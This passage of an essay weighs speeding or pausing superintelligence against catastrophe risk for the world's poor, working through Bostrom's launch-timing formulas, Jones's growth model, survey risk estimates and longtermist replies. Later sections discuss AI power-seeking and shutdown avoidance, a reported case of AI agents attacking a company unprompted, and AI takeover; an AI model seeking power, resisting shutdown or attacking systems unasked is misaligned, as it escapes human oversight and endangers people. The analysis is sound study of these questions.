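Whether delaying AI would help poor countries industrialise also depends on the length of the delay. Korea took about three decades to go from making wigs to making cars, and Rodrik's evidence suggests that industrialising through factories had become harder long before anyone proposed pausing AI. If a company postponed training by six weeks, Malawi would not have time to industrialise. A ten-year pause might give it time, but only if Malawi could open factories that existing machines don't already make unprofitable, and the pause would also delay whatever better AI could do for Malawian farms.

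Poor countries may have less to fear from waiting if they choose to wait. *There is no randomising a technological revolution* raises the possibility that the right advice to a minister is to wait a few years for capable, compact models rather than borrow for data centres. The e15 columnist agrees, since rich countries would bear the cost of development and the risk that the investment bubble bursts. This strategy works best if frontier developers keep improving their models. A pause would delay the most capable small models, although existing capabilities would probably keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

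Indermit Gill of the World Bank says that developing countries "must hurry", meaning that they should adopt existing tools. Proenca's estimate also supports faster adoption, because the $42.6 trillion is the value of shortening the lag by a year. Governments and donors could shorten it while frontier developers slowed down, without accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. If they do nothing about the lag, a faster frontier would still bring some benefits to a farmer in Niger sooner, mainly through cheaper imports and better seeds, but the call-centre worker in Manila would also lose her job sooner.

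## Weighing speed against catastrophe for people alive today

AI may affect the farmer in Niger and the call-centre worker in Manila very differently, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them both. Premise 4 holds that for the worst-off, the relief is worth this danger. Bostrom's paper on timing is the most detailed attempt to test this claim with numbers. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, though it may be gradual, and analyses the question from the person-affecting view. He wrote in an online reply to readers that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

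### The operation and the 97 percent

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will probably die of her heart disease within months without the operation. People who refuse superintelligence will likewise keep dying of the things that kill them now.

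His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy young adult's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, 60 would replace 1,400 and the limit would fall to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent.

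A reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that, in this calculation, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Bostrom answered that he meant 97 percent as the point below which life expectancy rises on these assumptions, not as an acceptable risk, and that the calculation does not account for who gets the extra years. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but who gets the extra years matters a great deal for the worst-off.

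### When waiting makes the launch safer

People can also launch later. Suppose safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a constant proportion each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The expected number of years left to someone alive today, if the launch comes t years from now, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt)) / m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p·e^(−kt)) × V

Here m is the yearly risk of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40. The chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today is p, and k is the yearly fall in that chance. V is the number of years people can expect after a successful launch. The first part of the formula counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, multiplied by the chance of living to see it and the chance that it goes well.

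The table gives some of his results for the best time to launch, with V at 1,400.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is most worthwhile when safety research makes slow but real progress. If there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little, and if progress is very fast, most of the danger is gone within two years.

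Launching now is better than a short wait if E(t) falls as t rises from zero, which happens when

p < (m − 1/V) / (m + k)

With V at 1,400, this threshold is 97 percent only if waiting does nothing for safety. It is 69 percent if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 19 percent if it falls by 10 percent, and 3 percent if it halves every year. The threshold is also the risk at which to stop waiting. If the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, the best plan under this formula is to wait about nine years and then launch, with a roughly 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

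Bostrom then drops the assumption that a person values the 1,300th year of life as much as the next one. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years at 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, and from zero to 29 years at 50 percent risk and 1 percent progress. He also allows for risk aversion, since few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This also lengthens the wait, though usually not by much. The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens it. With all three adjustments, and life after the launch twice as good as now, the best wait at 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress is about a year.

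### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably does not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before such a system exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next year, which together roughly halve it. Progress then slows again.

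If such a system is five years away, the risk today is 20 percent and early progress is 10 percent a year, the best pause after it arrives is about four months. At 50 percent risk, it is 16 months. Bostrom sums up the best approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If someone could also shorten the five years, the best plan at 20 percent risk would be to skip them entirely, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

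This result depends heavily on the rates he chose. Nobody has measured how quickly research makes superintelligence safer, because none has existed to study. Skipping the five years also means losing the safety research people would have done then, which would have cut the risk by about 40 percent at a rate of 10 percent a year. The trade is worthwhile in the model mainly because five years of ordinary deaths would take so many expected years of life from people alive today.

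The pauses in Bostrom's model are about as long as those Amodei asked for in 2026, but they often come later. Amodei wants developers to slow down before AI models reach critical levels of capability, while in Bostrom's calculations it is often better to speed up until that point and then pause.

### Why the worst-off might want it sooner

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and those near death cannot wait until a launch is safer.

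The threshold formula shows how much the second reason matters. For a cancer patient in Toronto with about two years left, m is 1/2. If success would give her 1,400 years and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching now is best for her at any risk below 83 percent. For a healthy 20-year-old with 50 years left, the threshold is 16 percent. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the patient's interests, which makes the best launch date for everyone together earlier.

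Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth does not make them better able to wait. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in years left is much smaller because of the difference in ages, but it does not close.

The claim that the worst-off have less to lose is more doubtful. Rich or poor, people killed in a catastrophe lose all their remaining years, so the poor have less to lose only if they have fewer years left or their years are worth less to them. Some of Bostrom's evidence suggests that people in bad health value their time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people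 who would have decided for them underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people still want to live, but it also counts against the idea that the sick would readily gamble with their remaining time.

### Four ways of counting a life

How strongly priority to the worst-off favours speed also depends on what makes one person's lifespan worse than another's. Bostrom considers four answers.

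| What makes a person better off | Whose interests get extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | People who will die younger | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | People who may die before 70 | Later |

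Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. Counting total years treats the two equally, which seems right. In rich countries, counting total years favours older people, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and so can expect longer lives. Bostrom doesn't know how it would work out in poor countries, where many newborns die.

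On the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. This is close to sufficientarianism, with a certain length of life counted as enough. The view makes the launch look worse because most of the 1,400 years no longer count, and because people under 70 have more to lose from a catastrophe than older people. The threshold can become very low. Suppose a 20-year-old in a poor country expects to live to 65, success would extend her life to 70, and years beyond that add nothing. She gains five years, and with a 10 percent yearly fall in risk her threshold is about 2 percent.

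Bostrom thinks people find the full cup attractive because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. That seems right about a 90-year-old who could be as fit as she was at 25. It is less clear that her next 50 years should count as much as the first 50 years of a child who would otherwise die of malaria. Someone arguing on behalf of the worst-off has reason to care more about the child.

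### If the gains reach poor people late

Bostrom notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but places questions about who would gain "outside the scope of this paper". A reader of the paper asked what would follow if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and on the simple rule any risk above roughly 1 in 80,000 would be too high.

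A less extreme possibility is that everyone gains, but poor people do so later. The calculation below is not Bostrom's, though it uses his framework. Suppose the gains reach a poor person 30 years after the launch, longer than HIV drugs took to reach half of the African patients who needed them. Until then she faces the same yearly risk of dying as before. Her expected years after a successful launch are then

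(1 − e^(−30m)) / m + e^(−30m) × V

If m is 1/40, she has a 47 percent chance of surviving the 30 years. The table shows how this changes the threshold when the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 percent a year.

| Expected years once the gains arrive | When they arrive | Expected years after launch | Launch now if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | At once | 1,400 | 19% |
| 1,400 | 30 years late | 682 | 19% |
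| 60 | At once | 60 | 7% |
| 60 | 30 years late | 49 | 4% |

When the assumed gain is enormous, the delay lowers the threshold by less than a percentage point. The poor person loses half of her expected years, but 682 is still far more than 40. When the gain is 20 years, the delay cuts the threshold by almost half. The threshold therefore depends much more on the size of the assumed gain than on the delay.

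A gain of 1,400 years of life requires superintelligence to end ageing and health services to deliver the treatment to everyone. A gain of 20 years is closer to what a poor country would get if it had the health care rich countries have now. Many of the extremely poor lack vaccines, drugs and hospitals that already exist, so the smaller figure seems a safer estimate of their gain in the first decades. It could still be too low, since a single injection that stopped ageing would be easier to provide than a hospital.

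The delay also means that the prioritarian step, giving extra weight to the poor, could favour a later launch. If the gain is 20 years and arrives at once for the rich but 30 years late for the poor, launching is best for the rich at any risk below 7 percent and for the poor at any risk below 4 percent. A somewhat shorter life expectancy among the poor does not reverse this. If poor people had 35 years left and rich people 45, the thresholds would be about 4 percent for the poor and 6 percent for the rich.

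A defender of speed can answer that AI would improve poor people's lives much more than rich people's. If life became twice as good for the poor once the gains arrived, their threshold would be about 10 percent even with the 30-year delay. So giving priority to the poor favours speed if AI makes them much richer as well as longer-lived. That is uncertain, because AI may also threaten their jobs.

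Gravely ill people benefit from an early launch only if the treatment reaches them in time. If the Toronto patient's treatment is ready soon after the launch, she should accept a very large risk. A patient in Zambia who also has two years left, but whose clinic would get the treatment 30 years later, would almost certainly die first. She would bear the risk of an early launch and gain nothing from it.

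Setting m at 1/40 probably overstates the harm of short waits. It implies that 2.5 percent of people, or about 200 million out of eight billion, die each year, but the true figure is about 62 million. People alive today do have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come decades from now. With the true death rate, the threshold in the first row of the table drops from 19 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. If the risk is 20 percent and a year's research would cut it to 18 percent, waiting a year prevents about 160 million expected deaths from catastrophe, while about 62 million people die of other causes. If the risk is 5 percent and the research cuts it by the same proportion, to 4.5 percent, waiting prevents only about 40 million. Longer waits do more harm per year because today's population gets older.

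### Jones on growth and risk

The economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction mainly against income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines an AI that raises consumption by g a year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's own consumption. It makes sense to keep using the AI as long as

g > δ × v

American data suggest that v is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, people should stop when v reaches 10. Extra money matters less to richer people, so v rises as they get richer, and the stopping time depends on how quickly it rises. If each doubling of income is worth the same to a person, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. If extra income loses its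 value somewhat faster, people should stop after four or five years, having accepted a total risk of about 4 percent.

Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. The choice between the two models therefore rests partly on what AI would provide. Bostrom's high thresholds depend on AI lengthening lives, and a farmer who only gets richer has less reason to accept the risk.

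Jones's rule gives some support to the poor accepting more risk. In the version where each doubling of income is worth the same, a person living on a fiftieth of American consumption values a year of life (v) at about two years of her consumption instead of six. If AI raised her income by 10 percent a year, she should keep it running for nearly 80 years, at a total risk of catastrophe of more than half. But if AI raised her income by only 2 percent a year, she should not run it at all, because 2 percent is slightly less than the 1 percent annual risk multiplied by her v. So the case for speed again depends on whether the growth reaches her.

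Under the other assumption, the same calculation gives her life a negative value, as if she would be better off dead. This absurd result shows the danger of applying a value of life taken from American data to the extremely poor. Informal arguments that the poor have little to lose can go wrong in the same way.

### How large is the risk?

Estimates of the danger vary too much to settle whether speed is worth the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, people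 with an excellent record of predicting events, was 0.38 percent.

Some prominent people give much higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity within three decades. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

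The superforecasters' figure favors launching now in every row of the table above, while Amodei's favors waiting. Someone who trusts the survey's 5 percent and expects a modest gain would launch now if the gain arrives at once but wait if it arrives 30 years late, because 5 percent falls between the last two rows.

Most of these estimates concern the chance that AI will eventually cause a disaster, after whatever precautions people take in the meantime, whereas p is the risk of launching today. That risk is probably higher, because the precautions have not been taken yet. On the other hand, some of the estimates include disasters that leave people alive, and Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One reader of Bostrom's paper gave the example of a few powerful people using obedient AI to keep everyone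 else in permanent servitude, which would count as a success in the calculation if the people in servitude lived long enough.

### Does waiting make AI safer?

The thresholds depend at least as much on k, the yearly fall in risk, for which there is even less evidence. The 10 percent figure is an assumption. For comparison, two researchers at MIT found in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen by about 7 percent a year since the late 1960s. Aviation is a favorable case because engineers could learn from each crash, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe.

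A year's delay also probably reduces risk much more if developers spend it testing a finished system than if they spend it waiting for permission to build one. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a year's pause just after a system capable of superintelligence exists would cut a 20 percent risk to about 11 percent, while a year's pause before it exists would cut it only to 18 or 19 percent. This is his main reason for thinking that a pause now is premature. If Amodei is right that researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models, a year's pause now would reduce the risk by an amount between these two.

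Testing can make waiting more useful. In one version of the model, developers run a safety test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and a system passes with a probability equal to its chance of being safe. Good results lead to an earlier launch and bad results to a later one. If the system is five years away and early progress is 10 percent a year, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent but lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe passes four times out of five. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure.

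In these estimates, launching well after the best date lowers life expectancy only modestly. A reader of Bostrom's paper reworked the example in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and found that waiting 11 years instead of 8 months reduces life expectancy by 10 percent, from 1,120 to 1,008 years. The same wait would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. People who care at all about humanity's survival beyond their own lifespans may well accept the delay, although the dying would bear most of the loss.

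### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, or if people warned of disaster and none happened, the public would be harder to persuade to be careful when the danger was real. Development might also continue in secret, in countries that refuse to cooperate, or in military programmes exempt from a national ban. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a system of control that governments could abuse, and a temporary halt could quietly become permanent.

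Economic harm is the item on the list that affects the poor most directly. Bostrom suggests that a pause could cause a recession, and rich countries in recession buy less from poor ones and often give less aid. A sudden halt might cause a recession because much of the world's recent investment has gone into AI, but a delay of a few weeks would not.

A critic replied to Bostrom that many of the dangers he lists are dangers of failed pauses. The critic argued that a successful pause would also cover research on chips and algorithms, so AI would not leap ahead when the pause ended, and that governments already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian. This is a fair reply, but governments have to choose among pauses that might fail. Bostrom's list also gives no probabilities, and someone could write an equally long list of ways haste could backfire.

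Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A developer with a lead over its rivals can use some of that lead to work on safety, and the pause ends on its own when they catch up. He finds this relatively attractive, though leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer and is harder to lift. An international ban might close the gaps that national ones leave open, but it is the most likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere else. The six-week delay that Anthropic adopted is closest to the first kind and creates few of these dangers. But if safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent a year, six weeks would lower a 20 percent risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

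### Consent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's comparison of AI development to surgery leaves out the patient's wishes, as if a central planner could decide when to operate without her consent. Ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that working out the consequences can help her make it. He added that the real decision about AI will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so what matters is which way people should try to push it.

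Surgery is a poor comparison here because nobody could opt out of the launch. With 1,400 years to gain, the Toronto patient should want to launch at a risk of 50 percent and the healthy 20-year-old should not. Whichever option is chosen, one of them would reject it. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out the launch, but it would also rule out a pause, since the patient objects to that. Anyone who thinks it is worse to impose a new danger on people than to leave them with an existing one has a reason to side with the 20-year-old. Without that distinction, the disagreement depends on how much weight each person's interests should get.

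People's wishes may also differ from their interests as measured by the formula. Bostrom accepts that an old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. These concerns may not cancel out in a poor family, where a sick mother often has several young children, each with far more years to lose than she has.

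Bostrom worries that the people who control a superintelligence might never launch it if they are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Each new group would postpone the launch while the sick died. He also mentions that some people may want to hurry for profit, influence or glory. A company head with such a motive could launch at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a woman in Niger whose clinic would not see the benefits for 30 years would have no chance to refuse.

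## The reply from future generations

Bostrom's model of the best launch date leaves out everyone not yet born. On the impersonal view their lives count too, and there could be a great many of them. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), its recent defenders all rely in some way on the enormous scale of that future. If they are right, the deaths caused by a year's delay may matter much less than a small change in the chance of extinction.

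### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom gave the classic version of this reply himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), 23 years before his paper on timing. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. With lives of a hundred years, each year's delay in settling it would mean about 10²¹ lives that never happen, or more than ten trillion a second. Bostrom's higher estimate, for minds running on computers powered by the stars, is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

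So far this is an argument for haste, since a civilisation that reached that stage one second sooner would gain trillions of lives. The "waste" in the title is the loss from delay, but the forum entry *Astronomical waste* points out that writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from extinction.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay progress by years or decades at most. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future, the same expected loss as from a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. Bostrom therefore holds that cutting the chance of extinction by one point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The number of people around each star doesn't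 affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses equally.

The argument assumes that a trillion good lives are much better than a billion, and that a life does not count for much less because it comes later. Someone who rejects either assumption can resist the conclusion, though Bostrom thinks it would still hold if both were weakened somewhat.

On Bostrom's assumption about how much superintelligence could reduce mortality, a year's delay would lead to 56 million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, or 1 in 140. *Astronomical Waste* also counts future generations, and on its reasoning a cut of one in a billion is enough.

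### Why speeding everything up may add little

Delaying progress by a year wastes a year of the distant future only if humanity ends on the same date either way. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve over time, so the total value of the future is the area under the curve. If all progress happened a year sooner, the curve would shift a year to the left. How much value this adds depends on whether the end of the curve moves too.

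If the date of the end is fixed, for instance because the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level:

gain ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × 1 year

But progress might also bring the end forward, as it would if people were going to destroy themselves with some future invention. Then there is no extra year at the end, and the result is a loss:

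gain ≈ −(present value per year) × 1 year

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares advancing progress to skipping a song on an album. If the songs keep getting better, skipping an early one gets you to the best ones sooner, but you hear one fewer song.

The earlier calculation counted benefits only up to a fixed date, so its conclusion that a year's delay loses a full year of AI's benefits assumed Ord's first case. In his second case, a delayed world gets all the same benefits a year later. A cancer patient who dies during the delay still misses them, since the extra year goes to people at the far end of history. Ord's result therefore weakens the case for speed on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view.

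He does not try to settle which case is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. The second case is a serious possibility with AI, because if AI arrives earlier, any catastrophe it causes would also come earlier.

Even if the date of humanity's end is fixed, Ord thinks it is hard for faster progress to matter as much as a better chance of survival. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical species does, and spends most of them at a high level, then advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks that improvement is much easier to achieve, since advancing progress by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive.

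Ord's argument concerns progress as a whole. Speeding up only some kinds, which he calls differential progress, can do more good, for example if better defences against pandemics arrive before better ways of starting one. Malaria vaccines and well-run clinics also seem safe to speed up, so someone who accepts his argument can still favour using them to help the poor quickly.

### How long the future is likely to be

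In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that all future lives count, but disputes the arithmetic. He considers a more modest scenario from Bostrom (2013), in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, and cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them on average.

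Those lives will happen only if humanity survives ten million centuries. For even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of that, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. Thorstad adds that people today may be able to make this century safer but can do little about the dangers of the distant future. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, surviving this century would give humanity only a few more centuries.

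The table shows how much this matters for a one-year delay that leads to 56 million deaths. Thorstad does not make this calculation, but the middle rows use his assumption of ten billion people alive at any one time.

| Who counts | Expected lives lost through extinction now | Cut in risk at which a one-year delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 140 |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk in each later century | 50 billion | 1 in 900 |
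| Future people too, with a 1% risk in each later century | 1 trillion | 1 in 18,000 |
| Future people too, a billion at a time for a billion years | 10 million billion | 1 in 180 million |

If the risk from AI is 20 percent and a year's research cuts it by a tenth, the risk falls by 2 percentage points, or 1 in 50, and the delay is worthwhile in every row. If the risk is 5 percent, the same research lowers it by 1 in 200, and the delay is worthwhile in every row except the one that counts only people alive today. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the reduction is about 1 in 2,600, and the delay is worthwhile only in the last two rows. When the risk is moderate or small, then, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much future people count.

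Economists sometimes discount the future because humanity might go extinct. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would last about 1,000 more years on average, which falls between the two middle rows.

Thorstad's corrections also affect how donors should spend money. Using one of their three models, other researchers had estimated that a $250 billion programme against engineered pandemics would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme protects only the present century, he gets $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Removing one danger is worth less when the world is more dangerous, which is his main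 point in *High risk, low reward*. This is a good reason to buy bed nets with money that might have gone to biosecurity. It has less bearing on pausing AI, which does not take money from bed nets.

The best reply to Thorstad is that risk may not stay high. In *High risk, low reward*, he calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and finds it poorly supported. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, answers that we don't need to be confident it is true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever reach near-zero risk, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills it first. Then surviving this century is worth a hundredth of what Bostrom claimed. In the last row of the table, the cut in risk at which a delay breaks even rises from 1 in 180 million to about 1 in 1.8 million, which is still tiny.

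This argument works for anyone willing to let a 1 percent chance of an immense future dominate the calculation. Many people aren't, and one reader commented that, in ordinary life, the expected payoff tends to shrink as the promised reward grows. Bentham's Bulldog also says the expected number of future people is infinite if there is any chance of infinitely many. The same reader replied that every option then has infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

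Some defenders of the time of perils expect advanced AI to remove the other dangers, which gives longtermists a reason to want it sooner. If wars, pandemics and the rest carry a 5 percent risk of extinction per century, each year without such AI adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk. A year's pause therefore makes extinction less likely only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.05 points, however long the future might be. If AI carries a 5 percent risk and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, the reduction is 0.5 points, well above that threshold. If AI carries a 0.38 percent risk, a cut of a tenth is only 0.038 points, slightly below it.

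### Is AI that dangerous?

The size of the risk therefore matters even to someone who counts every future life. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main arguments that the risk is high. According to this argument, power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it, and might permanently push humanity aside to get it. Thorstad replies that money also helps with almost any goal, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity.

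Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this. The best-known mathematical result in the field is that, in a simple model, most possible sets of goals favour avoiding shutdown, but developers do not pick goals at random. One of the informal arguments he considers is a well-known story about an AI that gives everyone tumours so that it can test cancer drugs faster. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do that, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

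A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do with real power. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, though that is far from seeking control of humanity. More importantly, the case for caution needs only a large enough chance that AI is deadly, not proof. But Thorstad's doubts could lower the estimated chance below the level that justifies caution. If someone put the risk at 0.1 percent, a year's research that cut it by a tenth would lower it by 1 in 10,000, and in the example above a pause would make extinction more likely overall. Thorstad also suggests that such doubts make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

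### Predicting the far future

Another objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of a policy over millions of years. Ord agrees that many effects fade, because a discovery someone makes today would usually have come later anyway. But he thinks extinction is different because it could happen in our time, it would rule out any recovery, and people could prevent it. A longtermist therefore has to predict only whether a policy makes extinction in the near future less likely.

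It is hard to predict whether a pause would make AI safer. A pause can backfire in the ways Bostrom lists, such as by moving development into secret programmes, and nobody knows how likely these are. This uncertainty is a stronger objection to particular policies than to caring about the far future. It is also an objection to speeding up, since someone who doubts that a pause would make AI safer has no better evidence that speeding up would.

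### Could AI carry on without us?

Some defenders of faster AI reject the assumption that human extinction would end everything valuable. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might be no civilisation for billions of years, or ever. If AI systems killed everyone, they might build a civilisation of their own, with more minds and better lives than humans would have had. These defenders conclude that a utilitarian who doesn't care what a mind is made of would see eight billion terrible deaths but not the loss of the future. The case for caution would then rest on the first row of the table, and they say anyone who disagrees is favouring their own species.

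Bostrom's 2003 argument was compatible with this, since he defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential. So the question is how good the future of such AI systems would be. They might have no experiences at all, in which case they could fill a galaxy without anyone in it having a good life. Defenders of the objection answer that many philosophers think the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and that we have no more reason to expect AI's values to be worse than ours than better.

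But the objection removes the case for caution only if the two futures have almost the same value on average. If there is a 90 percent chance that the AI future would be as good as ours and a 10 percent chance that it would be worthless, extinction still loses a tenth of the future's expected value. That only raises the required cut in the last row of the table from 1 in 180 million to 1 in 18 million.

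The stronger reply is that people who survive can still create AI successors later, once they know whether such minds are conscious and what they value. If hostile or indifferent systems take over first, nobody can undo it. Waiting could entrench human values that are worse than AI's, as a defender of speed might object, but later generations could at least change their minds.

The objection also doesn't help the worst-off much. If an AI takeover killed everyone, the farmer in Niger would die too, and the flourishing of her successors would not compensate her.

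### People who may never exist

The most basic objection to *Astronomical Waste* is that people who never exist have no claims on anyone. A woman who dies of tuberculosis because a cure came late has lost something, but nobody is worse off for never having been born. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should make people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. Thorstad, who sets this view aside in his own argument, thinks it may hold even when the number of possible future people is astronomical. If it does, the first row of the table applies.

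Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, which Thorstad retells in a blog post, makes it harder to accept that possible people don't matter. One war kills 99 percent of people, and the survivors could probably rebuild civilisation. The other kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war was worse by far more than the extra 1 percent of deaths. If possible people don't matter, those deaths account for most of the difference.

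The strict version also has implausible implications for ordinary policies. Bostrom points out that almost any large choice changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations different people are born. If a factory poisons a river for 200 years, the villagers of 2200 would not have existed had it never opened, so on the strict view it hasn't made them worse off. Few people can accept that conclusion. A more plausible version holds that it matters how future people fare, whoever they turn out to be, but not whether any exist.

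### Future poor people

Many of the people who will be extremely poor in 2045 do not exist yet, and a prioritarian has no reason to give their claims less weight than those of today's poor. Counting them makes delaying AI look worse. If AI's benefits build up slowly, most of the young children who would die because of a delay have not been born yet.

If advocates of faster AI development count the children who would die of malaria in 2060 because AI came late, they also have to count future people in the case for caution. Those include the children who would never be born if AI killed everyone in 2035.

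He has one consistent reply. On the more plausible version of the person-affecting view, he can say that the malaria deaths matter because those children will exist and fare badly, while the other children will never exist. But he must then accept that it would be no loss if there were no children after 2035, apart from the effect on people already alive. He must also still count future people in any catastrophe that leaves survivors. If a few people used AI to keep everyone else in servitude, or if civilisation collapsed for good, later generations would exist and fare very badly. So even on this view, some of the case for caution rests on future people.

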